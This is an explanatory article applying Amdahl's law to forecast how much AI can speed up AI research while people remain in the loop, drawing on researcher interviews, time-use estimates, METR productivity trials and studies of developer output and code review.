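# Amdahl's law and the limit on AI research speedup when people stay in the loop

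## What does Amdahl's law say about speeding up research?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. The part that doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, however fast the rest becomes. Economists and forecasters now apply this reasoning to AI research, where AI systems already write much of the code but people still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. If those decisions keep taking as long as they do today, they will limit how much faster the research can go, even if coding takes no time.

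Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say human labour could be a bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of research. Their example of a part that agents can't help with is "taste", the researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a case in which productivity rises sharply on automated tasks while the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Those human tasks then make up a growing share of the effective cost of research and eventually set its pace. Both papers use a growth model, but the basic idea can be shown with arithmetic alone.

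### Where the formula comes from

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the original argument at a computing conference in April 1967. Many engineers believed at the time that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would depend on joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) replied that "data management housekeeping" accounted for 40% of the instructions executed in production runs, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so it could not be divided among extra processors. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it, but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. He concluded that throughput could rise five to seven times at most, however much hardware worked on everything else.

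His paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint remark, but the formula is easy to recover. Let the whole job originally take 1 unit of time. Call the share of that time that speeds up p, and the factor by which it speeds up s. The untouched share still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The total speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and S approaches

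1 / (1 − p)

The remaining share, 1 − p, is the fraction of the original time that AI (or any other improvement) does not shorten. The speedup cap is the reciprocal of this share. Amdahl's own numbers fit this formula. Half of 40% is a remaining share of 20%, which gives a cap of 5, and a third of 40% is about 13%, which gives a cap of 7.5.

Real projects have more than two parts, and the formula extends to any number of them. If stage i took a fraction f_i of the original time and now goes s_i times faster, then

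S = 1 / (f_1/s_1 + f_2/s_2 + … + f_n/s_n), or more briefly S = 1 / (sum of f_i/s_i)

The fractions add up to 1. s_i is 1 for a stage that AI does not affect and below 1 for a stage that AI slows down.

When AI already does most of the work, a small change in the share left to people greatly changes the cap on the speedup. If AI's share rises from 90% to 95%, the share left to people falls from 10% to 5%, and the cap doubles from 10x to 20x. The actual speedup rises by less, unless AI is extremely fast at its share.

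| Share of original time that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI does that share 10 times faster | Speedup cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula also implies that a project can go S times faster only if its remaining share is at most 1/S. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from April 2025, had AI multiplying the pace of AI research by 25 at one milestone and by 250 at the next. Those speedups allow remaining shares of at most 4% and 0.4%. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that speedups of that size require AI to accelerate practically every detail of the work. In the discussion under his essay, he conceded that this objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, which assume AI that can compete with the best people at nearly the whole job. The arithmetic holds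 either way; the two sides disagreed about how much work would be left for people.

### The research loop

Most machine learning research is experimental. A researcher has an idea for improving a model, such as a new training method or a different mix of data, and usually cannot tell by thinking alone whether it will help. The researcher first chooses an experiment by guessing which of many ideas is most worth the time and computing power. They then write new code or adapt code from the last experiment, and get it running. After waiting for the computers to train or test the model, they interpret the results, judging whether the model really improved or whether a bug or luck explains the difference. They use that judgment to decide what to try next, and repeat the process.

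Some of these stages look easier to automate than others. Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and reports in *Automation of AI R&D* that they considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two real-world obstacles that tests of AI research skill tend to leave out: ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Newman also points to work that the simplified loop leaves out, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs.

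To see how the formula applies to such a loop, suppose a researcher's 40-hour week divides as in the table below. The shares are round numbers invented for illustration, and real figures are available from surveys and time logs.

| Stage | Share of week | Hours without AI | Coding 10x faster | Instant coding | Coding 10x, analysis 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
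| Coding | 45% | 18 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Waiting for runs | 20% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Analysis | 15% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Meetings and writing | 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100% | 40 | 23.8 | 22 | 19.8 |
| Speedup | | 1 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.02 |

Making the largest stage ten times faster speeds up the research as a whole by a factor of only 1.68, because the stages that did not speed up fill most of the new week. Waiting, for instance, takes as long as before, but its share of the researcher's time grows from 20% to 34%. Averaging the stage speedups, weighted by each stage's share of the original week, would give a factor of about 5, which overstates the gain because those shares change.

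Going from a tenfold speedup in coding to instant coding saves only another 1.8 hours, while making analysis three times faster saves 4. If AI did all the coding, meetings and writing instantly, but people still chose each experiment, waited for it and interpreted it as slowly as before, those remaining steps would take 45% of the original time, which would limit the overall speedup to about 2.2 times.

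### Stage speedup, researcher uplift and overall research speedup

Claims that AI makes research "faster" can refer to very different quantities, and one can be large while another is small.

A stage speedup is how many times faster one kind of work goes with AI than without it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated a similar quantity from 5,305 transcripts of the coding agent Claude Code, which seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared that with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Those figures cover only the tasks that staff handed to the agent, so they exclude other work such as meetings.

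Researcher uplift is the factor by which a researcher's total useful output per day rises. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it more precisely with a thought experiment in which an AI company could give up its AI tools and in exchange have every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, X times faster. The uplift, which he calls serial labor acceleration, is the X at which the company would be indifferent between the two options. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code does not necessarily have an uplift of 10.

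Overall research speedup is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they would without AI's help. Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, AI capabilities and experiment compute (the computing power used to test research ideas) as separate inputs to better algorithms, so the speedup depends on more than researchers. Staff who work faster but have the same number of chips cannot run proportionally more experiments.

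Greenblatt guesses that the speed of algorithms research is proportional to researcher uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If uplift is 4 and compute is unchanged, that research becomes about 2.15 times faster. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, so overall progress becomes only about 1.75 times faster. He is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and values across that range give quite different answers.

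Thomas Kwa of METR did a similar calculation with real figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026) estimated from this a researcher uplift of about 2.8. With Greenblatt's exponents, that uplift makes research and development about 1.8 times faster. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree. The eightfold increase is not itself a stage speedup, because the amount of code also depends on how many hours people spend coding.

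### Hours of work, elapsed time and the number of researchers

In the illustrative 40-hour week, the researcher works for 32 hours and waits for a machine for the other 8. Making coding ten times faster cuts the working hours from 32 to 15.8, a factor of 2.03, and the elapsed time from 40 hours to 23.8, a factor of 1.68. The elapsed time determines how soon a result will arrive. The working hours are a better guide to output per day, provided the researcher can fill the waiting time with a second project. Under Greenblatt's conversion, a 2.03 uplift would speed up research on algorithms by a factor of about 1.5 and AI progress as a whole by about 1.3, though these estimates rest on a series of guesses.

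Teams add a complication because they can finish sooner by putting in more effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which some fraction of the decisions needs human judgement, and treats that fraction as the sequential part in Amdahl's formula. In this model, total human effort grows in proportion to task size. A team working in parallel can limit the growth of elapsed time to the square root of task size, but it does not reduce the total effort.

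A researcher who works ten times faster is not equivalent to ten researchers, because ten people cannot split a chain of experiments in which each choice depends on the previous result, and they have to keep one another informed. Greenblatt therefore rates a company with X times as many employees well below one whose employees are X times faster. In an essay on parallelization constraints, Epoch AI suggests that these limits have mattered less in the past because most fields were short of researchers, and that they could matter much more if automation made research labour abundant.

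Hypothetical scenarios often assume both more workers and faster thinking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a case in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster. That is 900 times the cognitive labour, but computing power for experiments still emerged from the interviews as a likely bottleneck.

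### What the cap takes for granted

Liang remarks that Amdahl's law follows by algebra from the definition of the sequential share. The argument about AI research is therefore over whether research meets the formula's conditions, each of which is open to question. The cap assumes that researchers do the same work as before, in the same proportions, one stage after another, and that time saved is the right measure of progress.

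AI changes what work researchers do. Epoch AI, studying engineers' effort on the Codex coding tool, notes that without AI they would have built less, or built differently, so estimating how long their output would take to reproduce by hand overstates the time saved. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed between February and April 2026 similarly reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. AI can also create tasks. Liang counts the human effort of specifying what the AI should do, checking its output and correcting its errors. If such checking added 3 hours to the illustrative week in which coding is ten times faster, the speedup would drop from 1.68 to 1.49.

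Amdahl's law was formulated for parallel computing, and *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) lists a fixed split between sequential and parallel work among its assumptions. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson dropped that assumption and let the parallel work grow with the size of the computer. With 90% of the work parallel (p = 0.9) and ten processors (s = 10), his formula, (1 − p) + p × s, gives a speedup of 9.1, while Amdahl's gives 5.3. Researchers may be able to make a similar change if they can use more of the work that AI speeds up in place of work that stays slow. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and in the formula that Kwa uses, Amdahl's law is the special case where the elasticity is 0.

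Stages can also overlap. Many researchers write the code for one experiment while another is running. Faster coding may then save no elapsed time, because the run still takes just as long. In other projects, the overlap keeps a stage that AI cannot shorten from adding to the elapsed time, so the calculated cap is too low.

On time saved, *AI 2027* gives a counterexample, which Newman quotes. Suppose that writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, but AI is far better than people at choosing which experiments to do. Progress could still more than double, it argues, because each experiment would teach the researchers more.

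## How do machine learning researchers spend their time?

The 40-hour week that illustrated Amdahl's law used made-up shares of time for each stage, and real ones are hard to find. Few people have measured how machine learning researchers divide their hours, and most researchers describe their work to interviewers without giving numbers. The fullest account dates from 2024, before AI agents took over much of the coding. Its age is partly an advantage, because Amdahl's formula needs each stage's share of the time the work took without AI.

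### Epoch AI's interviews in 2024

Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). He invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. Four had worked on large language models, either at leading companies or on open-source models. The others worked on model architectures and algorithms, on improving models after their main training, or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Two of the eight were graduate students, and two did more management than technical work.

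Owen asked each of them to walk through a typical day and to say which tasks AI might automate within five years. He also showed them two test tasks for AI agents. One was to replace a language model's attention mechanism with a version that needs less computation, retrain the model briefly and measure the result. The other was to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. He then asked how much time they would save if AI could do work like this. Most of the few percentages in his report come from their answers, so they are guesses about time saved rather than records of how the researchers spent their hours.

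The table condenses what participants told Owen about each activity, along with his summary of how easily AI could take it over.

| Activity | Time it takes | Ease of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research direction | Little dedicated time | Harder |
| Planning individual experiments | No estimate | Unclear |
| Writing prototype code | Often time-consuming | Easier |
| Making working code faster or larger in scale | More than quick experiments need | Unclear |
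| Debugging | About 70% of coding time (one participant) | Easier |
| Organising large training runs | Some part of one participant's time | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Time-consuming | Easier |
| Analysing results | No estimate | Harder |

Six participants stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are very important, but their descriptions suggest that this work is quick. Owen could not say how quick, because researchers also form hypotheses while designing experiments and reading other people's papers. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. The 70% figure comes from participant P3, who reached it by counting everything after the code first fails as debugging. P3 expected a fairly complex training method to need about five rounds of debugging.

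The time people spend running experiments depends on the size of the experiments. P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs and when each was due to run, and P5 described launching batches of experiments and making sure none failed midway. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned this as a separate task. No participant estimated how much time they spent on analysis. P2 gave the example of going through a model's evaluation results to find where it does badly and which behaviour explains most of the errors.

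Participants disagreed most about how much of their job an agent could do if it could implement and run well-defined experiments. P4, who had once spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, said it would automate 60% of their time. P8 thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five participants were broadly on P4's side and three on P8's.

### The five-year predictions, two years on

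Owen classed two participants as pessimistic about automation over the following five years, four as somewhat optimistic and two as extremely optimistic. P1, one of the pessimists, thought that an AI assisting a person could improve productivity by at most 20 to 50%. P7, one of the extreme optimists, expected researchers to give instructions in ordinary language to a model that would manage the code and run the experiments. All eight expected automation over those five years to centre on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

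By 2026, coding had changed much as the two extreme optimists expected. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to company figures cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Raffel writes in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* that a language model can now write experiment code, implement baselines, look after running jobs, debug and analyse results. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. However, use may grow much faster than the time saved.

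P1's ceiling also looks low compared with the median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's 2026 survey, though those are self-reports from people who chose to answer a survey about AI tools and may well be too high. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, which can carry out whole tasks, whereas P1's ceiling applied to AI that assists while a person does the work. P1 acknowledged that AI that replaces labour could speed up research suddenly.

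The shared prediction about analysis has held up less well than the one about coding. Raffel includes analysis in his list, and Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already produce charts and find patterns across training runs. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. Raffel has heard that models are weaker at coming up with ideas, but suspects this may change soon. The predictions run until 2029, so the cautious participants could still be right about everything except coding.

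### What researchers saw as the bottleneck in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews about people's expectations, held in August and September 2025, after coding agents had begun to spread. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. The team looked for researchers who had written papers on self-improving AI and asked participants to recommend others, so the sample probably over-represents people who already had views on the subject.

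In 16 of the interviews, participants mentioned something that could hold back automated research. Computing power came up in 11 and data in five. Computing power had also come up in Forethought's interviews. One participant at a leading AI company called human time "a very key constraint on progress", and expected this constraint to disappear once models could reliably judge their own answers. Many participants described a path on which, until then, AI would speed up researchers but human oversight would still limit the pace. One professor expected companies to respond to that limit by trying to remove people from the process.

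Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to be worse at the first. Two of them said the hard part is validation, because AI can generate plenty of ideas but must still tell the good ones from the bad. If they are right, people would mostly be left to choose experiments and judge results, the activities that Owen's participants found hardest to express in hours. Field and colleagues did not ask about hours either. The eleven mentions of compute show that the concern is common, but not how much of a project's time is spent waiting for compute.

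### Time records from 2025 and 2026

The newer records contain more numbers, but none describes a typical week at a leading AI company. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown, with approximate hours for one project on using AI to write and evaluate multiple-choice questions. The project took about 80 hours over ten days: 8 for framing the research, 42 for building and operating the software pipeline, 12 for evaluation and statistical analysis, and 18 for other work, including collecting and formatting data. AI agents wrote the questions, so these hours cover only the work people still had to do.

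Software developers are a useful comparison because their work overlaps with the engineering half of AI research. *Time Warp* (2025) asked developers how many hours they had spent on each of about 16 activities in the previous week. Meetings and communication took 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging 9%, system design 6% and code review 5%, according to DX's *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays*. "Coding" here covers only new features. Tests and refactoring are counted separately, and each presumably took no more than 5%. Coding would therefore take at most about 30% of the week even if it included debugging, tests and refactoring.

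METR has come closest to measuring time directly, in its trial of AI tools with experienced open-source developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The researchers watched screen recordings of 74 tasks and labelled what the developers were doing. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, reviewing the AI's output, waiting for it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Using AI for some of the coding thus added work that developers didn't have without it.

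Logs from AI agents offer some evidence of how research time is spent when coding is already fast. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) recorded how research agents spent their elapsed time on five benchmarks. Waiting, submitting work and having it graded took 35% to 95% of a run's time. If everything else took no time at all, those runs would finish only 1.05 to 2.9 times faster. The 2.9 figure may be too high, because 36% of that run's time was unclassified. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly found that three agents spent most of their time on experiments, in projects lasting about 4 to 13 hours. People's weeks look different, partly because people can do something else while they wait.

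### What caps do these shares imply?

The table below applies Amdahl's formula to each breakdown, first assuming that AI does all the coding, so that coding takes no human time, and then that AI does all the analysis too. Only the multiple-choice project has a figure for analysis, 15%, so the same figure is used as a guess for Owen's participants.

| Whose time | Coding work absorbed | Cap with coding absorbed | Cap with coding and analysis absorbed |
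|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's P4 | 60%, including running experiments | 2.5 | 4.0 (borrowed 15%) |
| Owen's optimists, lower end | 50% | 2.0 | 2.9 (borrowed 15%) |
| Owen's P8 | 5%, reading the answer as 3 days in 60 | 1.05 | 1.25 (borrowed 15%) |
| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* | 52.5% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Software developers in *Time Warp* | 20%, coding and debugging | 1.25 | No comparable stage |

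If AI takes over only coding, none of these caps exceeds 2.5. If it did the coding that fills 60% of P4's time ten times faster instead of instantly, the speedup would be 2.2. Taking over analysis as well raises P4's cap from 2.5 to 4. That would still leave a quarter of P4's original time, but the 25-fold speedup in *AI 2027* allows at most 4%. On these figures, speedups of that size would require AI to take over much of the planning, communication and other work too.

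AI was already writing the questions in the multiple-choice project, so its caps, unlike those for the other projects, measure only how much faster the project could still get. They don't include any speedup AI had already provided.

### Why the figures are weak

Owen's eight participants are too few to give an average, and the difference between P4 and P8 is probably real, since they do different work. That difference also makes any average cap ambiguous. The mean coding share of P4 and P8 is 32.5%, which gives a cap of about 1.5, but the mean of their separate caps is about 1.8. The lower number fits better if both contribute fixed amounts of work to the same project, and the higher one if they work independently and their outputs add up.

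The caps are also sensitive to small errors. An error of up to ten percentage points in either direction in P4's estimate would put the cap between 2 and 3.3 if AI took over only coding, and between 2.9 and 6.7 if it also took over analysis.

Nobody knows how accurately researchers remember their hours, but METR's survey gives reason for doubt. It also asked respondents how they divided their work time, and impossible answers to that question were by far the most common problem in the data. METR flagged respondents whose minimum estimates for separate activities added up to 150% or more of their time. It has not published an analysis of the time shares, saying it lacked the capacity, though the sample included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students.

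Logs don't fully solve this problem. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) used 483 messages that people had sent to coding agents to estimate the human effort in a research project. It estimated reading time from the length of the agent's last reply, using assumptions about how fast the person read and how much of the reply they read. When the researchers checked 49 messages by hand, they changed the category of 30. They had picked many difficult cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower. The logs also missed thinking, preparation and reading that happened elsewhere, and the paper concludes that its estimates can't be used to compare research efficiency.

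Even with perfect records, it would be unclear what counts as coding. Owen found that researchers move back and forth between stages. Someone writing code for an experiment may hit an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause and run a smaller experiment to test it, and might log all of this as debugging. P8 described code that runs without errors but produces mathematically wrong results. Finding such a bug takes much the same judgement as analysis. If a quarter of P4's 60% turned out to need a person's judgement, P4's cap would fall from 2.5 to 1.8.

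The stages also depend on one another. Two of Owen's participants argued that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results, and P8 regarded writing the code yourself as part of good research. A researcher who no longer writes the code may need longer for the analysis. In the multiple-choice project, 6 extra hours of analysis would lower the cap on the speedup from 2.1 to 1.8.

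The figures can also leave out waiting. A researcher who codes one experiment while waiting for another to finish may report a week full of coding and no waiting. Owen's estimates cover working hours, so the speedup caps derived from them provide little information about elapsed time.

Finally, a task's share of people's working hours can differ from its share of a project's duration. Owen's senior participants described spending less time on engineering as they moved towards managing others, although his shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), emphasises that engineering stayed central to their work. Suppose one research lead spends 10 hours a week choosing experiments for a team of ten, who together work 400 hours. Those 10 hours are 2.5% of the team's labour, which suggests a 40-fold cap on the speedup. But if the rest of the team can't start until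 the lead has chosen, the choice takes up a quarter of a 40-hour week, and the cap is 4-fold. These two cases look the same in surveys that average hours across job titles. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into more than sixty tasks, which would make surveys more precise, but it doesn't give the hours spent on each.

### Why quick decisions can still matter most

Owen's participants spent little time choosing what to work on, so having AI do the choosing would save little time. In the illustrative week, choosing experiments takes 4 of the 40 hours, and an AI that chose instantly would make the research 1.11 times faster.

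But the choice affects the value of the other 36 hours. P3 called finding a topic "such high leverage", because a project on an uninteresting question stays uninteresting however well the researcher carries it out. If the AI's choices made the average experiment 10% less valuable, the whole gain in speed would disappear. The break-even loss of value always equals the share of time saved, because saving a share f of the time multiplies speed by 1/(1 − f), and losing a share f of the value multiplies the result by 1 − f.

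A 10% loss may be easy to incur. One PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few have a very large effect. The student doubted that models would learn to recognise the exceptional ones, since models tend to learn what is typical of their data and even experts with decades of experience struggle to do so. If the student is right, an AI could choose sensibly most of the time and still lose much of the value by missing a few ideas. The counterexample in *AI 2027* assumes instead that AI would choose far better than people do.

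As other stages of the work get faster, the case for keeping a person in charge of choosing experiments weakens, unless the person's choices are much better. If coding were instant, the example week would shrink to 22 hours, and the same 4 hours of choosing would make up 18% of it. AI could then choose somewhat worse experiments than a person and still produce more value per week.

### A proposal to measure researchers' time

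In 2024 Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to find out where their time goes. Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the University of Oxford made a more detailed proposal in March 2026, as one of 14 ways to track the automation of AI research. Software would record what researchers do on their computers, and an AI system could sort the on-screen activity into categories. AI companies would do the tracking, while nonprofit research organisations and other third parties could build the software.

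Eight of the proposed categories cover ordinary research work, including writing and debugging code, designing experiments and forming hypotheses, running and monitoring experiments, analysing results, and meetings. The other three cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing what they produce, and debugging their behaviour or output. Companies would report the mean and median percentage of time spent in each category and track these figures over the years. Under the proposal, a large shift from ordinary research to working with AI would count as strong evidence of automation. The hours people spend reviewing AI's work would also show how much human oversight actually takes place.

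The authors rate the proposal as moderately feasible. Employees may object to the monitoring, and detailed breakdowns could reveal a company's priorities to competitors. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for several of their other measures, but not for researchers' time. Companies that adopted the proposal could therefore keep the results to themselves.

For Amdahl's law, the means would be more useful than the medians, because the median shares of different activities may not add up to 100%. The proposed categories would also need changes. They combine choosing a hypothesis with designing an experiment to test it, although Owen's participants thought choosing the hypothesis was harder to automate, and they don't include a separate category for waiting.

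Timing is a bigger difficulty. Tracking that starts now would record weeks in which AI already does much of the coding, so coding would look like a small part of research. The original share can be estimated if someone also knows how much faster coding has become. If coding takes a share g of the week today and goes s times faster than it used to, and nothing else has changed, its original share was

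gs / (gs + 1 − g)

If a researcher now spends 10% of the week coding and codes ten times faster than before, coding would once have taken about 53% of the week. If the speedup were three times, it would have taken 25%. The coding speedup is uncertain, with METR's estimates ranging from 1.5 to 13 times, so starting to measure time use late would leave a wide range of possible baselines. Today's 10% would still be useful for looking ahead, because it means that even instant coding could make this researcher's work only 1.11 times faster than it is now.

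Chan and colleagues acknowledge that software would also miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the office, and that it can't measure how much mental effort an hour of reviewing takes. Researchers may do much of the work of choosing experiments and interpreting results while away from the office. If so, the software's records would be most reliable for coding and least reliable for the work that people are likely to keep longest, so the share of work left to people could be larger than the records show.

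## Do faster tasks lead to faster finished work?

The caps calculated from researchers' time are only predictions. If Amdahl's law describes this kind of work, a large speedup in coding should lead to a smaller speedup in delivering the finished product, because people still do the later steps at their old pace. Software development is a good place to test this because developers' tools record the date of each step, from changing a line of code to publishing the program.

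### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store code and work on it together. They used records of public projects from 2022 to 2026 and Microsoft's internal data on its coding assistant. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; supervised agents, which edit and run code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return the changes for review.

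Developers often adopt a tool just as they get busy, which can make the tool look more effective than it is. To allow for this, the economists matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Going back a year also kept most hidden AI users out of the comparison group. They measured how far the adopters' weekly output exceeded the comparison group's 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

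In the table, a commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and a release is a packaged version for users. The last column shows only the agents' output, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
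| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Added up across the generations of tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release total excludes autonomous agents because they could not publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, so most of the gain still did not carry through to releases. Claude Code was the only supervised agent with a clear effect on releases, an increase of 29%. The estimates for GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

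Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The rise was less sharp in Google's app store and the Chrome extension store. But the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores.

The study has weaknesses. When the economists applied their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, adopters' commits rose by 23%, so some of the measured gain from AI may reflect when people adopt tools rather than AI itself. The percentages are averages across developers, so people who rarely code count as much as full-time programmers. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The releases data cover only the minority of developers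 who had published a release shortly before adopting. Software that companies keep private is mostly missing.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records fill part of that gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests, the sets of changes added to the main code, within a year. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used AI and when.

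The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use.

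The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, even though a target like this encourages it. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall, and developers worked only about one extra day a month. These figures don't measure the value of the added code.

The extra code put pressure on the people who had to review it. The company was also growing, and its total volume of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

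| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

If people had kept reviewing as before, output would have grown much less, by a rough estimate. The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, so reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests. If the company had still required comments on 39%, and reviewers had worked no faster, total volume could have grown only to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Output per developer would have risen by a factor of about 1.13 instead of 2.09.

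So human review would probably have been a bottleneck, and the company avoided it by having people review less. Pull requests that still received a written comment moved slowly. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume rose sharply, 114 hours at the peak, and 73 hours in 2026.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures would miss slow damage to the code. The size of the productivity gain is also uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI, and estimates of the average effect of adoption from other statistical methods range from 14% to 42%. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the conditions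 were so favourable.

### Why people misjudge their own speedup

AI research has no public equivalent of these records. Most figures come from asking staff how much AI helps them, and METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong the answers can be. METR randomly chose which of their tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

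The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. According to Platformer, participants mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5, which came before today's agents. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, equivalent to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

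METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely higher. Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

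As trials get harder to run, surveys matter more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an internal survey that METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. Staff typically put their productivity uplift at about 4x. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, complained that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity uplift, or whether the company believed the 4x figure.

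Survey results depend heavily on whether the question asks about speed or value. In its own survey, METR found a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but may hardly matter to the project. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer with speed in mind. If so, Anthropic's 4x should be compared with METR's 3x for speed, and the different model and workforce might explain the remaining gap.

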